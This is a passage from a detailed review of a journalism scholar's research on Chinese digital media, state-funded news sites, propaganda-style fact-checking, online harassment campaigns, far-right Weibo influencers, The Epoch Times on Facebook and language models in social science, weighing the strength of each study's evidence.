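Fang uses a "push and pull" model to explain the difference between zimeiti and newspapers. The people who work in a medium push it towards politics or away from it, while the state, businesses and civil society pull from outside. Reporters at market-oriented newspapers pushed towards politics. They shared professional ideals, and belonging to the state system gave them some protection. Zimeiti owners have neither, and they depend on internet companies that prefer to avoid politics. Fang says they "deliberately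 choose" to push away from politics. But he also says political control forces the industry to avoid risks, so its public statements are poor evidence of what owners would write about if it were safe.

In The China Project's *The money behind China's non-state, nationalist media diet*, Fang said that most suppliers of news content on social media were now zimeiti, because institutional media are too tightly controlled to produce enough. His study found that most zimeiti avoid original reporting, especially of hard news.

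### Interviews at state-funded news sites

Pengpai, known in English as The Paper, started in Shanghai in July 2014. The government funded it and allowed it to publish original news, which private sites may not do. In *The State-Preneurship Model of Digital Journalism Innovation*, Fang and Repnikova (2021) asked whether this arrangement could help journalism survive the loss of newspaper advertising. They use "state-preneurship" to describe projects that are funded mostly by the state, grow inside a state media group and directly involve officials in the innovation. They interviewed 43 people, including founders, reporters, propaganda officials and investors, mostly in the summer of 2016, with follow-up work until 2019. They also compared Pengpai with eight later projects on funding, newsroom organisation and journalistic culture.

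Fang and Repnikova estimated the Shanghai government's initial investment in Pengpai at 300 million yuan, with a further 610 million from state-owned companies. What's on Weibo's *China Digital* gives only 100 million for the initial funding, so these figures are uncertain. Pengpai hired more than 300 journalists. By the end of 2016 it had over 3 million daily users and was China's fifteenth most popular news app, while none of its imitators made the top 50.

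Officials wanted to guide opinion online and to please Beijing. Two Shanghai leaders who had supported Pengpai later moved up to the central government, and people in the city widely believed that the site had helped them. Officials with such motives have good reason to withdraw their support if a site becomes a political risk. In Wuhan, the government promised 80 million yuan for an investigative reporting site, then withdrew the funding before the launch. The site became Jiupai, a news aggregator run by an algorithm, and the journalists lost their jobs. The Xinjiang government closed Wujie, a promising site based in Beijing, after an open letter calling for Xi's resignation mysteriously appeared on it.

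Officials changed the organisation of newsrooms quickly. They had newspapers in the same group share material, and in Jiangsu they gave the new site the exclusive right to publish breaking news. Journalists' habits changed much less. At Shanghai Observer, reporters wrote clickbait headlines for two or three months before worrying about the standards of their parent newspaper. Journalists outside Pengpai generally felt they were following instructions. Pengpai's founders had more freedom, but they left in less than two years to start Pear Video, where they could own shares.

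Fang and Repnikova conclude that state-preneurship produces fast but largely unsustainable changes. Pengpai kept its funding, but its critical coverage faded, partly because journalists feared cuts and censored themselves. Most of the other sites stayed open with less money and never became influential.

Their explanation for Pengpai's success is less well supported. A founder told them that his team would have experimented even without government money, while journalists elsewhere were obeying orders. That is plausible, but Pengpai was also the first of these sites, had far more money than the others and grew out of the Oriental Morning Post, a fairly independent commercial newspaper. With one success and eight failures, interviews can't separate these causes. Fang and Repnikova also argue that officials' control over operations held back innovation more than political control did, but political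 fears ended the experiments at Jiupai and Wujie.

Fang and Repnikova treat funding and culture as separate dimensions and attribute journalists' reluctance partly to their view of themselves as an educated elite. *Cultural constraints in digital adaptation*, a University of Glasgow thesis (Zhao, 2025), examines state ownership as an influence on newspapers' culture, which in turn affects their ability to innovate. If ownership shapes culture, more reliable funding might not solve the problem, because the same owner would still be in charge.

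Pengpai also appears as an example of propaganda in the 2018 study of participatory persuasion. *Digital Media Experiments in China* (Repnikova and Fang, 2019), a companion article about the site, describes an attempt to create journalism that appeals to the public and helps spread the Party's message. By 2016, Fang had described the site as having a commercial face but "the heart of Party media", a remark that What's on Weibo repeats.

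### Is quality journalism dead or dispersed?

Fang has also studied people who report outside professional newsrooms. "Hyperlocal citizen journalism in Hong Kong: Resilience through community newspapers", which he wrote with M. Feng and C. H. Tse, appeared in the journal Journalism in 2024. "Hyperlocal" usually refers to news about a single neighbourhood or district.

That year he also wrote a six-page essay, *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead; It's Just More Dispersed Than Ever*. According to the Made in China Journal, it describes where reliable information can still be found as restrictions grow. Fang covers state-owned institutional media, independent professionals, citizen journalists and people who work across borders, and discusses the problems that the dominance of platforms causes them.

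Fang had sounded gloomier three years earlier, when he talked to Zeng Ming for the China Media Project about the decline of market-oriented media and of Guangzhou. The two positions are compatible, since Zeng's move from a newspaper to GQ and then to his own company is an example of the dispersal the essay describes, and Fang already saw in 2021 that lifestyle magazines had created new opportunities.

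His research with Repnikova gives another reason to think that the decline of market-oriented newspapers doesn't mean the end of good journalism. They point out that China Youth Daily, a Party-owned newspaper with little outside advertising, had published many sensitive reports. When the coronavirus broke out in Wuhan, many outlets produced high-quality investigations before censors stopped them and demanded positive coverage. In their view, critical journalism in China has always depended more on whether officials and journalists share some goals than on how outlets make money.

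But "not dead" is a low standard that a few good outlets would be enough to meet. Fang's own studies suggest that several of the survivors are weak. Pengpai became less critical, and most zimeiti avoid reporting. Zeng had a team of about ten and said he couldn't publish daily even with more money, because too few people in China could write or edit such long articles. He expected to need five to eight years to build a team of 50 to 70. Zeng, Shou Ye and Fang had all worked at Southern Weekly, and it is unclear where the next generation will learn journalism if large newspapers can no longer afford to teach it.

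A map of outlets can show that good journalism still exists in many places, but measuring how much China has lost would require counting investigations, or paid investigative reporters, and comparing the totals with those from about 2010. Who can read the journalism also matters. In 2024, Fang and Y. Luo published a study of citizen journalism by a Chinese-language community on Instagram. China blocks Instagram, so readers there need special software to see the community's work.

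## Work on misinformation, platforms and language models

Between 2021 and 2024, Fang published four studies of how people mislead, smear or silence others online. Two are about the Chinese state and those who help it. The other two are about far-right influencers on Weibo and an American newspaper with roots in a religious movement that China has outlawed. He has written one short article on language models, in 2023.

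### Fact-checking as propaganda

Fang's chapter in *Disinformation in the Global South* (Wasserman and Madrid-Morales, 2022) opens with the punishment of eight people in Wuhan for "spreading false information" about pneumonia, which police announced on 1 January 2020. One of them was Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had warned former classmates on WeChat about seven cases of SARS. The disease turned out to be Covid-19, but Li was right that it was dangerous, and he died of it that February. The case fits an idea Fang takes from the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who described rumours as "improvised news" that people put together when they need information and can't get it.

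Fang examined the two most prominent Chinese sites that checked claims about the pandemic. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, hosts the Joint Rumour-Debunking Platform, and the technology company Tencent runs Jiao Zhen. He and an assistant collected the sites' articles from every other day between 18 January and 30 June 2020, and recorded the topic, rating and sources of each of the 751 different articles. Fang also read the regulator's own articles about the pandemic and used a human rights group's list of people punished for their posts.

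Both sites looked like the American fact-checker PolitiFact, with green labels for true claims and red for false ones, but neither explained how it chose or rated claims. About nine in ten articles on each site cited only one source. On the official site, 63 per cent of the sources were government organisations, compared with 20.4 per cent on Jiao Zhen, which relied more on experts. Both sites rated every claim that questioned the government's response as false. In June the official site also rated as false the claim that the pandemic had damaged China's foreign relations, citing only a government white paper and a deputy foreign minister.

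Jiao Zhen was somewhat more independent at first. In the first month, 74.3 per cent of its articles were about the virus and how to avoid it, but from March, 71.2 per cent were about the government's response, all of them positive. Fang attributes the change to growing official pressure. Readers' questions may also have changed as they learned more about the virus, though that wouldn't explain why the coverage was never critical. The site was cautious even on medicine. A pharmacist writing for it found no solid study showing that an antibacterial lotion for women prevented diseases such as SARS, yet the site rated the claim "no conclusion". Fang suspects that it was afraid to offend the authorities, because Xi Jinping supports traditional Chinese medicine.

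In Fang's account, the state misleads the public by imitating independent fact-checking, and the police punish people who contradict it. By 21 February, the police had handled 5,511 cases of spreading false or harmful information. Fang notes that the punishments and the fact-checking articles peaked at about the same time, and takes this as a sign of coordination. This is weak evidence, since both would have peaked during the worst weeks of the outbreak even without coordination. An article on the regulator's website is stronger evidence, because it tells officials to "grab with both hands", by publishing information and cracking down on rumours.

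The chapter provides strong evidence that the sites depended on the government, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong, because Fang recorded their ratings without checking whether they were correct. Many of the official site's articles in April denied local outbreaks. China was then reporting fewer than 100 new cases on most days, so many of those denials may have been accurate. Chen and Lu (2024), who cite Fang in a study of rumour-debunking, point out that the information the government debunks isn't necessarily false and may just be unwelcome.

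### Who is behind an online attack?

*Wangbao (Cyberbullying) and Jubao (Reporting)* (Fang, 2024) finds that victims of campaigns against critics of the Chinese authorities often can't tell who is attacking them. *Wangbao* is online abuse, and *jubao* means reporting someone to a platform or the authorities. Fang studied 25 of these campaigns between 2019 and 2022, interviewed 13 victims, and surveyed 52 journalists and content creators who had experienced politically motivated harassment.

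One target was Vicky Xiuzhong Xu, a journalist who had worked on a report about Uyghur forced labour for an Australian research institute. In April 2021 media outlets and influencers called her a "race traitor". The state newspaper China Daily printed a screenshot of a video with a claim about her sex life, but only hinted at the claim in its own text. The attackers were trying to discredit the report by discrediting her, and they misled the Chinese public.

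Fang calls the state's role "strategically ambiguous". The state encourages hostility towards critics and provides channels for reporting them, and other people then attack them for their own reasons, such as nationalism, a personal grudge or a wish for attention. This lets the state deny responsibility. The state's role is unclear even at the Global Times, which belongs to the People's Daily, because some interviewees said its editors chose many of their targets to attract readers and make money.

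The victims tried to tell whether a campaign had state backing from its timing, language and consequences. They said a campaign by ordinary users usually follows something the victim has just said and rarely lasts more than two weeks, while a state-backed one may use older material and go on for over a month. Ordinary users swear and publish private details, while official outlets are more formal. Victims also fear state-backed attacks more because police action may follow. In the survey, 53.8 per cent feared that their parents could lose their pensions, and 80.8 per cent reported emotional distress.

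From the interviews Fang distinguishes three levels of involvement:

- The state initiates some campaigns. In July 2021 a foreign ministry spokesman mocked a Bloomberg ranking of how well countries were coping with Covid-19, and attacks on its authors followed immediately.
- It endorses others after they have begun. State media had praised the director Chloé Zhao for her Golden Globe, but joined in the attacks once nationalists found mild criticism of China in her old interviews.
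- It tolerates the rest, often against private citizens, by leaving the abuse online.

Zhao's case shows that the clues victims rely on can mislead them. Some interviewees regarded the use of old material as a sign of state involvement, but ordinary users had found the old material used against Zhao. Fang says he wanted to learn how victims understood the attacks, not to establish who was responsible. That is a sensible limit, but the word "strategic" goes further than his evidence, because victims can describe their confusion but can't know whether officials intended it.

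One interviewee's account does suggest official control, with one part of the state starting a campaign of abuse and another ending it. She was covering a disaster in China for a Western news organisation when she received a lot of abuse, which she blamed on the local city government. It stopped after her employer complained to the foreign ministry.

The survey percentages say little about Chinese journalists in general. Fang found respondents through other respondents, and everyone he surveyed had already experienced harassment.

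### The Chinese alt-right

Some of the people who spread false or hateful material in China have no apparent connection to the state. In *How dark corners collude*, Yang and Fang (2021) studied Weibo influencers whose views resemble those of the American "alt-right", a loose far-right movement hostile to feminism, immigration and equal rights for minorities. They searched for insults such as "feminist bitch" and "white left", a term of abuse for liberals, and kept accounts with more than 2,000 followers. Each researcher read the accounts' recent posts, and they agreed on 55 influencers. Five accounts disappeared during data collection. Yang and Fang analysed 28,623 posts that at least two of the remaining 50 influencers had published or shared since January 2015.

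Software sorted the posts by vocabulary, and Yang and Fang identified six main topics, three Chinese and three international. Four of the six were largely about Muslims. The influencers also recirculated conspiracy theories about American politics, including a claim that without the electoral college, the Democrats could win every election by cheating in California.

Yang and Fang describe how the influencers adapted foreign material for Chinese readers. One method was to present the majorities in China and the West as victims of the same threat. After a complaint was posted about halal food at a trade fair in Shaanxi, someone added a picture of German milk with a halal label. Another method was to use Chinese metaphors for foreign news. When a British judge sentenced an Egyptian man for rape, a user called the man a "foreign lord", a Qing dynasty term for privileged foreigners, to suggest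 that refugees got special treatment. In this study, private influencers mislead their followers, although they also appeal to the state to act against minorities.

Among the 50 influencers, 28 per cent of possible reposting links existed, compared with 7 or 8 per cent in an earlier study of extreme-right networks in Italy and Germany. Yang and Fang conclude that the influencers coordinated. But people with similar opinions can repost one another without any plan, and a single repost in more than four years was enough to create a link. Only 8.3 per cent of the reposts came directly from another influencer in the group.

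When Fang studied the nationalists known as Little Pink, he questioned a label that others gave them. Here he and Yang apply the label "alt-right" themselves, though they accept that the influencers may not see themselves that way. The reposting links are still good evidence of a community.

Fang told the Taipei Times (2021) that this community was small but growing. While still at Pennsylvania, he had told the Columbia Journalism Review that Islamophobic posts on Chinese social media came from a small group but had increased drastically since 2016. The Weibo study can't confirm either increase because Yang and Fang chose their accounts in 2019 and looked back from there, so they missed any that had closed earlier.

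### How The Epoch Times found an audience

In *The dark side of entertainment*, Peng, Yang and Fang (2023) asked which posts had attracted The Epoch Times's followers on Facebook. Falun Gong, the movement that China outlawed in the late 1990s, founded the New York-based outlet. The Epoch Times began as a newspaper critical of the Chinese government and became a prominent supporter of Donald Trump, spreading false claims, including that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 election. By November 2021 it had 9.1 million Facebook followers, more than its right-wing rivals Breitbart and Newsmax.

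They analysed 117,274 Facebook posts from 2013 to 2020 and compared posts about American politics, posts about China and entertaining videos. The videos came from companies that buy promising clips from ordinary users and license them to publishers for between $50 and $5,000. Only 6.2 per cent of the posts had one of these videos, but those posts received about 25 times as many likes, shares and comments. Posts about American politics received about 3.5 times as much engagement, while posts about China received over 70 per cent less.

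Peng and colleagues also looked for "ripple effects", their term for gains in followers and in engagement with later posts. In weeks when the videos' share of posts was one percentage point higher, the newspaper gained about 0.13 per cent more followers, or around 10,000 people in December 2020. A larger share of videos was also followed by more engagement. Posts about American politics had no clear effect on later engagement, and follower growth was slightly lower in weeks with more of them. The videos therefore seem to have brought in new readers, while the political posts excited existing ones.

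This way of misleading people differs from the others Fang has studied because a funny video needn't contain anything false. It builds an audience to which the same account can later send false claims. Fang had seen Chinese official accounts attract readers in much the same way, with health tips and other harmless material.

The evidence is better for the first step than for the second. The newspaper spent heavily on Facebook advertising, which the main calculation of follower growth leaves out, so some of the growth may have come from adverts that ran in the same weeks. The later engagement was with posts of all kinds, including more videos. Peng and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the newspaper changed its followers' views, or whether it used the videos to spread its politics or just to make money, but they call for more public scrutiny of entertainment media and the licensing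 companies. Before that, it would be useful to know how many people who came for the videos ever read the newspaper's political posts.

### Algorithms and ChatGPT

CUHK lists the influence of platforms and algorithms among Fang's current research, but these studies don't test it. Yang and Fang cite research that found American alt-right channels on YouTube only a few clicks from mainstream ones, and say that recommendation algorithms might therefore help radicalise people. Peng and colleagues write that ranking systems show already popular content to more people. One victim in the cyberbullying study, a critic of the government, thought that smears by state media spread freely, but that algorithms limited the reach of attacks by ordinary government supporters because the subject was politically sensitive.

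Fang's article on language models grew out of an experiment by the journal Communication and Society. In July 2023, 12 communication scholars, including Fang's mentor Joseph Chan, questioned ChatGPT about their discipline and how AI might affect it. The journal published the highlights as *A Dialogue Between Chinese Communication Scholars and ChatGPT* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), with ChatGPT as the first author in the suggested citation. The journal invited Fang and another scholar, Xiao Xiaosui, to comment.

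*Who is ChatGPT* (Fang, 2023) uses the answers and other recent research to consider three increasingly demanding roles for a large language model in social science: a diligent student, a reliable research assistant and an independent principal investigator. A student can do well by explaining what others have found, while an assistant has to carry out tasks accurately, such as sorting hundreds of articles by topic. A principal investigator leads the project and must decide what is worth studying and whether the results answer the question.

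He discusses three issues that affect these roles. The first is training data. Gaps or biases in the text a model learns from can affect its answers, which is a particular concern for research on China, where censors remove so much. The second is prompt writing, because a small change in the instructions can change the result. The third is whether a model that works by statistical probability can have cognitive ability. This matters most for the role of principal investigator, because an assistant who doesn't understand the project can still be useful if somebody checks the work.

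Fang advised social scientists to stay calm, keep control of their research and look for ways to combine their own abilities with those of language models. Xiao was more reserved. In *Human-Machine Friendship is as Tranquil as Water*, he compared three runs of the same interview, found that GPT-3.5 understood and answered questions only superficially, and recommended keeping a certain distance.

Both were writing about the models of 2023, and AI systems can now do much more research by themselves. But Fang's advice to keep control doesn't depend entirely on the models being weak, because somebody still has to answer for a study's conclusions.

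According to Reletter, the News Lab issue on deepfakes described how an X user had exposed many cases of people using face-swapping technology to make pornography. It is unclear whether Fang or his co-writer wrote the issue. The sources consulted contain no statement by Fang on AI safety, AI regulation, Chinese chatbots or the use of AI in newsrooms.
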